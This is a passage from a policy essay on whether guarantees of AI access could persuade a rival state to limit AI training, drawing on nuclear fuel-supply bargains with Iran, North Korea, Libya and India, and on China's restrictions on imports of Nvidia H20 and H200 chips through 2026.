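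Oyer (2026), in *Trump deal gives Iran $100s of billions more than Obama nuclear pact*, also counts up to $24 billion in unfrozen assets and concludes that Trump gave Iran far more than Obama had. "Promised" would be more accurate than "gave". According to AFP's *The $300 Billion Iran Fund* (2026), nobody had specified who would pay into the $300 billion fund, and how the plan would be carried out depended on the final deal. The administration also tied the incentives to Iran's "performance" in reopening the strait and in the nuclear talks, according to The Irish Times' *Trump administration considers $300bn fund for Iran if deal is upheld* (2026). American officials told reporters that sanctions would be waived but not permanently ended, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

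Iran did get some immediate benefits. On 22 June the US Treasury allowed it to sell oil until 21 August, according to Geo News' *US authorises Iranian oil sales amid talks on final peace deal* (2026). The United States also committed to start removing its blockade immediately and finish within 30 days. These gains were real, but most consisted of lifting restrictions the United States had itself imposed, much as Baldwin's boat-rocker offered to stop rocking the boat.

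About two weeks after the two sides announced the deal, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, but fighting resumed on 8 July, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal. The two governments fell out over shipping before the hard bargaining over enrichment began, so the failure shows little about whether $300 billion could have changed Iran's mind.

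Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had never been enthusiastic about the memorandum. He permitted its signing but said he held a "different view" of what it should contain, and warned that meeting the Americans would not mean accepting their position. Even a very large benefit may not persuade everyone who can block a deal, since some of them may see accepting it as surrender.

### Where things stood in December 2026

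By 7 December the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the spring. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that an American blockade of Iran's ports was still in force and that Iran was still claiming attacks on shipping. An Iranian naval commander said that only five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month (about 120 a day) before the war.

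Diplomacy had briefly looked more promising in the autumn. By the end of October JD Vance, the American vice president, had written to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks, and *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported on 9 November that negotiations were under way. Three days later Trump said that the United States did not need a deal, because "we've got their money" and the strait, and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) also quotes him as saying on 4 November, less than five months after he signed a promise not to start another war with Iran, that striking the country had been necessary and that he would "do it again".

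Araghchi said in early December that Iran did not trust the United States. Washington could earn that trust by either meeting seven Iranian demands or taking confidence-building steps that would let the two sides begin technical discussions of those demands, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that Araghchi still called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiation, which suggests that Iran found at least some of the memorandum's terms attractive.

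The uranium remains, and two bombing campaigns have left IAEA inspectors knowing less about Iran's program than they did before. On 13 November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stores its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, and asked for urgent access. It also wanted design information about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors had been due to visit on the day Israel attacked in June 2025.

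### Why the bargains failed

| Offer | Benefits that arrived | How long the target kept its side | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Fuel oil, often late; no finished reactor | About 8 years on plutonium, less on enrichment | Cheating by the target and slow delivery, in disputed proportions |
| Libya, 2003 | End of most sanctions, diplomatic relations, oil investment | Until the government fell | The weapons bargain held, but the wider assurance failed |
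| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief for about 28 months | More than 3 years | The United States withdrew |
| Iran, February 2026 | None | Never began | Iran did not want the benefit or trust the supplier |
| Iran, June 2026 | A temporary oil licence and a promised end to the blockade | A few weeks of truce | Fighting resumed before the main terms were agreed |

Only North Korea clearly cheated while it was receiving benefits. Iran broke the 2015 limits too, but only after the United States had stopped providing the benefits promised in return. A could concentrate on inspections and on delivering its AI services in stages if cheating were the usual problem, but in the other cases it would have had to worry about its own future governments at least as much as about B. New American administrations turned against both the Agreed Framework and the 2015 deal, and a guarantee meant to last for decades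 would have to survive many elections.

The American withdrawal in 2018 broke a promise that Iran had found credible enough to accept. This did the most harm eight years later, when Witkoff offered fuel backed by the same president's word. In the notation of the earlier example, the chance of delivery, *r*, had fallen, and the benefit, *G*, was already small. The June 2025 strikes probably also raised Iran's estimate of *q*, the chance of attack even if it complied. They did not show what would happen to a country that gave in, because Iran had not given in, but Iran had learned from them that negotiating offered no protection.

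It is harder to say whether distrust or dislike of the benefit mattered more in February 2026, though Iran's earlier decisions offer limited evidence. In 2005 and 2006 it rejected fuel arrangements involving Russia, which it trusted more than the United States, because they required it to give up or suspend enrichment at home. In 2015 it accepted limits from a government it deeply distrusted, because it could keep enriching on a small scale. This suggests that a more trustworthy supplier would not have been enough by itself, but that a more acceptable demand might have been. However, other things also changed between 2005 and 2015, including much harsher sanctions and a new Iranian president who wanted a deal.

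A's offer to B resembles the 2015 deal in that B could go on training models below the limit. This is useful because B's engineers would keep their skills and its government could tell the public that it had not surrendered the technology. If A demanded that B stop training altogether and use A's models, B would have good reason to answer as Iran did in Geneva.

### How much can three countries show?

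These cases are a poor sample because they cover only three countries, and Iran accounts for three of the five offers. The United States was the leading coercer every time, so the record may show more about American politics than about benefit guarantees. The cases also influenced one another. North Korea and Iran drew lessons from what happened to Gaddafi, and Iran judged the 2026 offers by what had happened in 2018.

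The best-known cases are famous partly because they went wrong. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a plutonium plant from France, threatening South Korea's nuclear trade and hinting at damage to the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase, kept American protection and went on to build a large nuclear power industry. Few people remember this as a crisis, and a fuller count would include more successes like it. But South Korea was an ally, so it could believe that the United States wanted it to prosper.

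Ukraine, another omitted case, points the other way. In 1994, under heavy diplomatic pressure but no threat of bombing, it agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel, financial help and assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. As in Libya, the material benefit proved more reliable than the promise of safety. Ukraine received the fuel, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

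B is also stronger than all these countries. North Korea, Libya and Iran had small or isolated economies, and none had a nuclear weapon it could rely on when it began bargaining. If B were China or the United States, it could retaliate against A's data centres and economy, so A would have stronger reasons to keep its word.

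## Do supply guarantees protect the recipient or make it dependent?

A could gain leverage over B even if it kept every promise, because a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on a foreign power's AI cannot easily refuse that power's demands. Economists described this danger in trade long before AI, and several governments have faced it when buying nuclear fuel.

### How a benefit turns into a threat

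The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade gives one country power over another. Both countries lose if trade stops, but the one that would lose less, or could replace the trade sooner, can threaten to stop it and demand concessions. Germany was in that position before the Second World War. In 1938 it took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria bought only about 1 percent of Germany's.

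A large economy does not guarantee this kind of power. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (*When global trade is about more than money*, Harvard Gazette, 2025).

By Hirschman's reasoning, B might be safer paying a fair price for A's models than receiving them free. If B paid, A would lose revenue by cutting B off, whereas ending free supply would save A money. B might also be safer if it supplied A with something that A could not easily replace.

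Hirschman considered pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) looks at whole networks, such as the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also shut others out, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. A could do both to B's ministries through hosted access.

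The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were more optimistic. They expected states to depend on each other and new hubs to appear over time, so that coercion would hurt the coercer too. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs usually become more dominant, at least in the short to medium term. Both views could apply to A and B. If B were China, it could retaliate by withholding minerals or manufactured goods, but those shortages might take months to hurt A, while B's hospitals would lose their AI the day A cut it off.

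The dilemma for B follows from a little arithmetic. Let *G* be the value of the guarantee to B, as before, *S* the value of whatever B could use instead, and *T* the cost of the disruption while it switched. Losing the guarantee would then cost B

*G* − *S* + *T*.

A guarantee valuable enough to replace a national program also gives the supplier a way to threaten the recipient. In the earlier example, B lost 50 by giving up its program, so without any threat of attack it would accept only a guarantee worth at least 50. If nothing could replace A's models and the disruption caused a further loss of 10, A could later threaten B with a loss of 60 by cutting off access. B would have lost the same amount in the missile strike, but A would not have to use force.

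A substitute worth 40 would reduce the loss to 20. But if B could have had that substitute anyway, A's guarantee would add only 10, which is a weak reason for B to stop its AI program. A could escape this dilemma by providing the substitute itself, in a form it could not take back. A might not want to, because cutting B off is also its simplest way to punish B for breaking the training limit. But A could also use that power against B in a dispute over trade or territory.

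### How India lost its fuel supplier

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to a nuclear power station with two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India promised to use only American enriched uranium there and to accept safeguards on it. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, set out these terms in a debate in the lower house of the country's parliament, transcribed in *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (Lok Sabha, 1981).

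Fuel deliveries slowed after India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1978 Congress passed a law that, after a grace period, allowed fuel exports only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, arguing that the new law could not change the 1963 agreement. American officials said they had to obey the law. When India asked for a formal assurance of uninterrupted supply, Washington replied that the agreement made one unnecessary, but informally let India know that further fuel would be hard to get.

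In May 1980 the American nuclear regulator declined to license two shipments of nuclear fuel to India, and President Jimmy Carter overruled it. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, told Congress that a refusal might let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement. India could then say it was free to reprocess the used American fuel, which contained plutonium. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against the shipments, but blocking them required both chambers, and the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Only one shipment arrived, although Rao had told the American secretary of state that October that India needed the other at once. Muskie (1980), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, reported Rao's complaint that earlier delays had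 left Tarapur running below full capacity.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier under the 1963 agreement. According to *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), from India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha, France then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, and India refused. The two governments eventually agreed, and France supplied Tarapur for about ten years. But France joined the NPT in 1992 and, as Business India (1993) reported, demanded safeguards on all of India's nuclear plants before it would continue. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that some Indian officials suspected the demand was a ploy to make India sign the treaty.

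When Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in 2001, Washington objected that the sale broke the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while Moscow said it fell under a safety exception, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. After the group exempted India from its rules in 2008, a Russian company won a $700 million contract to supply fuel for Tarapur and other Indian reactors, as World Nuclear News' *Russian industry celebrates at home and away* reports.

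The guarantee failed, but so did the attempt to use it as leverage. India never opened all its facilities and never signed the treaty. It could hold out because Tarapur supplied only a small part of the country's electricity, because other countries were willing to sell, and because it held used fuel that worried the US government. If A's models ran much of B's economy and no other country's models were nearly as good, B would have none of these advantages.

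Americans had a grievance too, since they believed India had broken its promises about peaceful use. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief from an American group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that the United States should suspend deliveries through France before the agreement ended in 1993, when it would lose that remedy. A and B could easily have such a quarrel, each convinced that the other broke the bargain first. A's legislature could also stop the supply without meaning to break a promise, by passing a general AI export law whose terms B could not meet.

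### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

Owning part of a supplier might seem safer than having a contract with one. In 1974 the shah of Iran lent $1 billion to France's atomic energy commission to help build the Eurodif enrichment plant, in which Belgium, Italy and Spain also had shares. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the plant's enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

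Eurodif began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, and it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then demanded its loan back, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled only at the end of 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for the uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

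Iran still owned 40 percent of a company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif, which gave it the same 10 percent stake it had begun with. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that the 1991 settlement gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to enriched uranium. Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran, although it exported fuel to almost 100 reactors worldwide.

Iranian officials cite this episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, but their case is weakened by the fact that Iran itself cancelled the contract and got its money back with interest. The episode does show that a shareholding may do little to secure supply when the plant is in another country. Only French law governed Eurodif, whereas Urenco, a rival enrichment company owned by British, Dutch and German interests, operated under a treaty between the three governments. If B received shares in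 A's AI companies instead of access to their models, it might collect dividends for decades and still have no AI in a crisis.

### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA later created a uranium reserve for countries that lose their supplier for political reasons. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the agency could raise $100 million elsewhere. The Arms Control Association (2015) says the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had met this condition by May 2009. Kazakhstan offered a site at a metal plant in its east, and the last of the uranium arrived in December 2019.

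The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor or reload it three times, according to the IAEA. That is very little for a world that had about 450 power reactors when the bank opened, as The Diplomat (2019) noted. It could help one country with a small nuclear program through a few difficult years but could do little for a country with a large program.

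A country can ask for fuel only after an exceptional supply disruption, and only if it cannot buy it on the market, from another government or from anyone else. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of declared material in its latest report on the country, and its board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. The country then pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

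These rules would have excluded India, which had no comprehensive agreement, and they would exclude Iran today. The bank therefore protects a country that everybody agrees is behaving well from a supplier with an unrelated complaint. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the host plant, that no country had requested fuel since the bank opened. This could mean that the bank discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off, or that the market was already working well, and we can't tell which from the bank's record.

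An AI reserve with similar rules would help B if A tried to use the supply as leverage in a trade dispute. But if A accused B of breaking the training limit, the accusation B would have most reason to fear, the reserve would help only if someone other than A decided whether the accusation was true.

### Why many countries distrusted the fuel bank

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that stayed out of the Cold War alliances, thought that guaranteed fuel was a disguised attempt to stop them from making their own. They had grounds for this, because in 2004 President George W. Bush had proposed that exporters guarantee reactor fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. In June 2009 developing countries on the IAEA's board held up plans for its fuel bank. The board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six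 members abstaining, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The bank's conditions do not require a country to renounce enrichment, but critics feared that suppliers would later press countries to do so.

India, a founder of the movement, had already expressed similar suspicions about Tarapur. In the 1981 debate one member of parliament, Samar Mukherjee, said the United States was delaying fuel to "blackmail" India into accepting its conditions. Another, B. V. Desai, wanted several suppliers so that India would not rely on any one country, even the Soviet Union, which he considered very friendly.

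Supporters of fuel guarantees reply that importing fuel is normal and usually harmless. South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no enrichment plant. Kazakhstan mines about 40 percent of the world's uranium, and The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakh Uranium for Asia* (2026) describes sales to Japan, South Korea and China. If foreign supply were as dangerous as the critics claimed, there would probably be far more cases like Tarapur.

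The reply is convincing for most countries, because they are not in a serious dispute with their supplier and could turn to another seller if theirs let them down. B would be relying on a state that had recently threatened to bomb its data centres. Its position would be closer to that of Iran, which refused free American fuel in 2026.

### Why dependence on AI could be worse

A country that loses its reactor fuel supplier has time to respond, because a reactor usually runs for a year or more between reloads and spare fuel can be stored. Davenport thinks Iran's large stock of research reactor fuel may partly reflect earlier difficulty in getting it. During the Tarapur dispute, an Indian member of parliament said in October 1982 that the prime minister expected the remaining stock to last until 1984. Indian diplomats could therefore argue with France for months without causing power cuts.

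A hosted model gives its users no such interval. B could save the software and designs that A's models had already produced, but it could not store the answers it would need next week. A could switch off the service in minutes, or do something much milder, such as slowing the model for one ministry or withholding the newest version. A threat to impose a small, easily reversed penalty is more believable than a threat to launch a missile strike, so A might make it more often. B could also find it hard to prove that A had done anything, because a slightly worse model may only have had a bad update, whereas a short delivery of uranium can be detected by weighing it.

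Farrell and Newman say their argument is unlikely to apply to commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no network. Uranium ore fits this description fairly well. Enrichment fits it less well because a few companies dominate it, and frontier AI that runs on the supplier's own computers fits it very poorly. This is one reason China has worried about relying even on American chips, which at least keep working after delivery.

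In one respect, AI is easier to replace than reactor fuel. Manufacturers make fuel assemblies for particular types of reactor, and a new supplier may need years of testing and licensing. A company can often switch to another AI model within days or weeks, if a good enough one is available. Having several suppliers would therefore protect B well, provided they were independent of A. In the Tarapur dispute, France replaced the United States as India's fuel supplier but later adopted the same demand for inspections of all nuclear facilities, and India had to look for another supplier. Similarly, a second AI provider in a country allied with A might stop service on the same day as A. A weaker model from a neutral country could be a better reserve, since a hospital that lost the best model would much rather have last year's than none.

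*Local copies* of a model's weights would let B keep running the model on its own computers after a quarrel with A. In the earlier arithmetic, if the copy were worth 35 to B and kept most services going, so that the loss from disruption was 5 instead of 10, B would lose 20 in a cut-off instead of 60. The copy would gradually fall behind A's newer models, and B would need enough chips and spare parts to run it. A would also give up the control that comes with hosting. A could keep more of that control by placing the weights in escrow with a neutral party that would release them only if A stopped service.

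B could also insist on a *retained domestic capacity*, meaning engineers, data centres and permission to train models below the limit. India had some such capacity. It tested its own mixed-oxide fuel, made partly from plutonium, as a substitute for imported uranium at Tarapur, and Rao could tell parliament in 1981 that the station would keep running even if American supplies stopped. For B, this capacity would matter because a local copy would have to last until B could build an acceptable replacement. That might take six months, or ten years if B had let its engineers leave.

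Such a quick recovery would worry A, because engineers who could replace A's models in six months could probably also break the training limit soon after deciding to. American officials had a similar worry about how fast Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb. Inspections could reduce A's worry by giving it early warning. If A instead refused to let B keep any capacity of its own, B would have a strong reason to build a secret program as insurance against a cut-off.

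## How has China answered American offers of AI chips?

China's response to American offers of AI chips is the closest real example of the choice facing state B. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in the summer of 2025 it began offering to sell some of them. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips, but the Chinese government blocked or delayed most purchases. By late 2026, only a small fraction of the chips on offer had reached the mainland.

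### The H20 and Lutnick's remark

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, made the H20 for China by weakening an existing chip to meet American export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss, mainly on stock it could no longer sell. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration assured Nvidia three months later it could resume sales.

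Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reasoning on television on 15 July. He said the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted to sell enough of them for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia said it could not. Over the following weeks Chinese officials asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips, and discouraged them from ordering it. The Financial Times reported that some of China's leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting. In September the regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip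 designed for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200

The United States then offered a much better chip, the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's newest chips but which no Chinese chip could match. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the policy change to a meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. That December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing applications case by case.

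A factory in Taiwan made the chips, and Nvidia then had to bring them through the US so that the US government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

Chinese customs officials stopped the chips that January, and the government told companies to buy them only when necessary. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, had American permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. On 14 July a senior American official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

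Beijing eased its restrictions a little that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but China's main economic planning agency had to approve every purchase, and it wanted companies to keep most of their chips off the mainland. Officials suggested housing them in Hong Kong, which had too few data centres and uncertain power supplies. In late August, after the first chips had been delivered, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

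By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each cost about $30,000, that would be some 80,000 chips, while the American licences allowed roughly a million. Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt would be permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

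The day before, the Commerce Department had issued its new limits on overseas data centres, which required companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get licences for advanced American chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing was therefore protesting American limits on chips while blocking chips that the United States had agreed to sell.

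### The demand that Beijing overrode

Chinese companies would have bought far more if their government had let them. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules permit, with a combined list price above $35 billion. AsiaOne published all these figures. The unofficial prices show that Chinese suppliers could not meet the demand, but because they reflect both governments' restrictions, they do not show what the companies would pay in an open market.

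Smuggling is further evidence. On 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent 11 hours answering questions from members of Congress in private. One of them, Gregory Meeks, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that the lawmakers focused on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Huang maintained that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

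Chinese developers also rented chips that they could not import. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer it cites thinks some of that training may have happened in data centres outside China.

State A should not assume that demand for its models inside B would be enough for B to accept them. B's government might refuse them for the whole country even if B's hospitals, banks and software companies all wanted them.

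### Why did Beijing refuse?

Chinese ministries have said little about their reasons for limiting the H200, and much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources in the press. Observers have suggested five motives, some of which fit the evidence better than others: anger at an insult, suspicion of hidden controls, bargaining for better chips, protection of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and fear of dependence.

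Lutnick's remark probably did some damage, since regulators began their campaign against the H20 about two weeks later. But an insult in July 2025 does not explain why officials were still rationing a different and better chip 16 months later, or why they let some through in between. The remark may have mattered more as information, because a member of Trump's cabinet had told Chinese officials something they would otherwise have had to guess, that the United States wanted to make China dependent.

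The fear of hidden controls also had some basis. American legislators had proposed making exporters build location tracking into AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues had described software that would require authorization before a chip switched to training. Even so, Chinese officials told companies that they could use H200s in Hong Kong, and let ByteDance and Tencent install thousands on the mainland. A chip with a secret off switch would be nearly as dangerous in Hong Kong as in Shenzhen. Suspicion could explain why officials particularly discouraged using the H20 for government work, but it doesn't explain well why they would keep ordinary companies' chips a few miles outside the mainland.

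If Beijing was bargaining, it did well at first. It spurned the H20, and within five months the United States was offering the H200. Beijing then refused most H200s, perhaps hoping for Blackwell chips, which Trump said he had not discussed with Xi. The best test would be for the United States to offer Blackwells and see whether Beijing let them in freely. The United States has not done so, and bargaining remains possible as a secondary motive. But bargaining does not easily explain why officials steered companies towards Chinese chips for much of their work, because that policy would make sense even if no better American offer ever came.

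Protecting Huawei and avoiding dependence are much harder to tell apart. now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, summarising the Financial Times, says Beijing wanted the H200s kept offshore to support mainland chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. Both motives lead to the same policy, because a strong Huawei is China's main way to escape dependence on Nvidia. But if officials had cared only about Huawei's current sales, they could have let in more foreign chips once Chinese suppliers fell short. The tripling of prices suggests they accepted a shortage, and slower progress in AI, to build an industry that could supply the country later.

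The uses Beijing allowed for the chips it approved are the clearest evidence that it was willing to build Chinese models with American equipment but tried to keep that equipment out of everyday services. In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that officials would allow limited purchases of Nvidia's H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for running them. A better foreign chip helps most in training, which happens in a limited number of large projects, while running models is how AI reaches hospitals, shops and offices. If Chinese companies ran everything on Nvidia's chips and wrote their software to suit them, switching would be slow and expensive.

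In 2026 China wanted foreign help with the most ambitious training and wanted to rely on itself for everyday services. A's offer to B would do the reverse, supplying the everyday services and forbidding the most ambitious training. If China's choices are a guide, B would find this the least attractive way to divide the work.

### What China says it wants

China's leaders had announced a policy of self-reliance before Lutnick spoke. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China had to master core technologies such as advanced chips and build a system of AI hardware and software under its own control. In October the party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several technologies, starting with chips.

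China's stated aims also include prosperity. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, health care and public services. The plan set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Good foreign models could help China reach those targets, so a government in its position would have some reason to listen to A.

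Abroad, China presents itself as an opponent of monopoly. In July 2025, eleven days after Lutnick's interview, Premier Li Qiang told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. In an action plan released the same day, China called for international cooperation on computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. These proposals build on its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China claimed a right for every country to develop AI, whatever its size or political system.

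Chinese officials used similar arguments in 2026. In October, after Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry accused it of suppressing Chinese companies and said their progress came from long investment in research and innovation. The ministry also asked the United States to make good use of the two countries' new AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that in November the foreign ministry called the limits on overseas data centres "typical economic coercion" and complained that the United States was holding back China's high-tech industries. Since the foreign ministry used the word "coercion" for a licensing rule, it is unlikely to use a milder word for A's threat to destroy data centres.

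Some of this is ordinary diplomacy. Governments that are behind in a technology tend to oppose monopolies in it, and China has itself restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that foreign manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. But the Chinese government evidently means much of what it says about self-reliance, since it has left 600,000 of the best chips it can legally buy sitting in Hong Kong while Chinese companies pay triple for the few that get through.

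### Would a promise of prosperity answer these aims?

A guarantee of excellent AI services would answer only some of China's concerns. It would help spread AI through the economy, and if A published its terms and offered them to every country, A could say it was sharing the benefits of AI, as China asks. But China wants to develop the technology as well as use it, and A's limit would forbid the most advanced development. The guarantee would also leave A with something close to the monopoly that Li warned about, even if A ran it generously.

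China's leaders would also dislike becoming another country's customer, because they present China as a supplier of AI to the developing world and would find such a deal awkward to explain to their citizens. Li's proposed organisation would have its headquarters in China, and his government offers to help poorer countries build up their own AI. Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download.

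A could address this in its offer by accepting the same training limit for itself, giving B a vote in the body that ran the guarantee, and supplying chips that B could use to train its own models below the limit. These changes would all reduce A's advantage somewhat, but they would also bring the offer much closer to what China has asked for and make it harder for a government with China's stated principles to dismiss. More free services would do little to satisfy a government whose main objection was to relying on A for them.

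China might still accept some bargains. Its public statements are opening positions, and in the summer of 2026 it relaxed its import rules when companies needed better chips to compete with American rivals, though it did so to strengthen its own AI program.

### How closely the case resembles A's offer

The United States offered to let Nvidia sell chips to China at a commercial price and took a share of the proceeds. It never gave China a guarantee, and it could withdraw permission at any time. China's own import limits may have contributed to Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200, but a Chinese official who had argued against relying on American chips could still reasonably feel vindicated. China might have responded differently to a binding promise of supply for 20 years.

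The United States was not threatening to attack Chinese data centres either. In the notation of the earlier example, *p* and *q* were both close to zero, so China could judge the chips on their merits. B would be comparing A's offer with a cyberattack or a missile strike, so it might accept terms that China could comfortably refuse.

Other differences make the case more discouraging for A. The Trump administration did not ask China to stop training large models in return for the chips, and the H200 would have made China's AI program stronger. China still turned most of the chips away. B would have to give up part of its program and also become dependent on A, so it would probably want a far better offer than the one China refused.

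Refusing American chips was also easier for China because its developers had other ways to get computing power, including smuggled chips and chips rented overseas. The rule of November 2026 is meant to make both harder to get. If it succeeds, refusing will hurt China more. Beijing's next decision about the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, if Nvidia is still willing to deliver them, will then better show how much it would give up to avoid depending on the United States.

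## Which AI benefits are worth having and safe to give?

In the imaginary case, state A offers state B only the use of its models, but it could also offer chips, medicines, money or a vote. Clare and colleagues sort such benefits into the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money the systems earn. B would care most about what a benefit is worth and how easily A could take it back. A would worry that the benefit could help B rebuild the program it had given up or strengthen its armed forces.

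### The use of A's models

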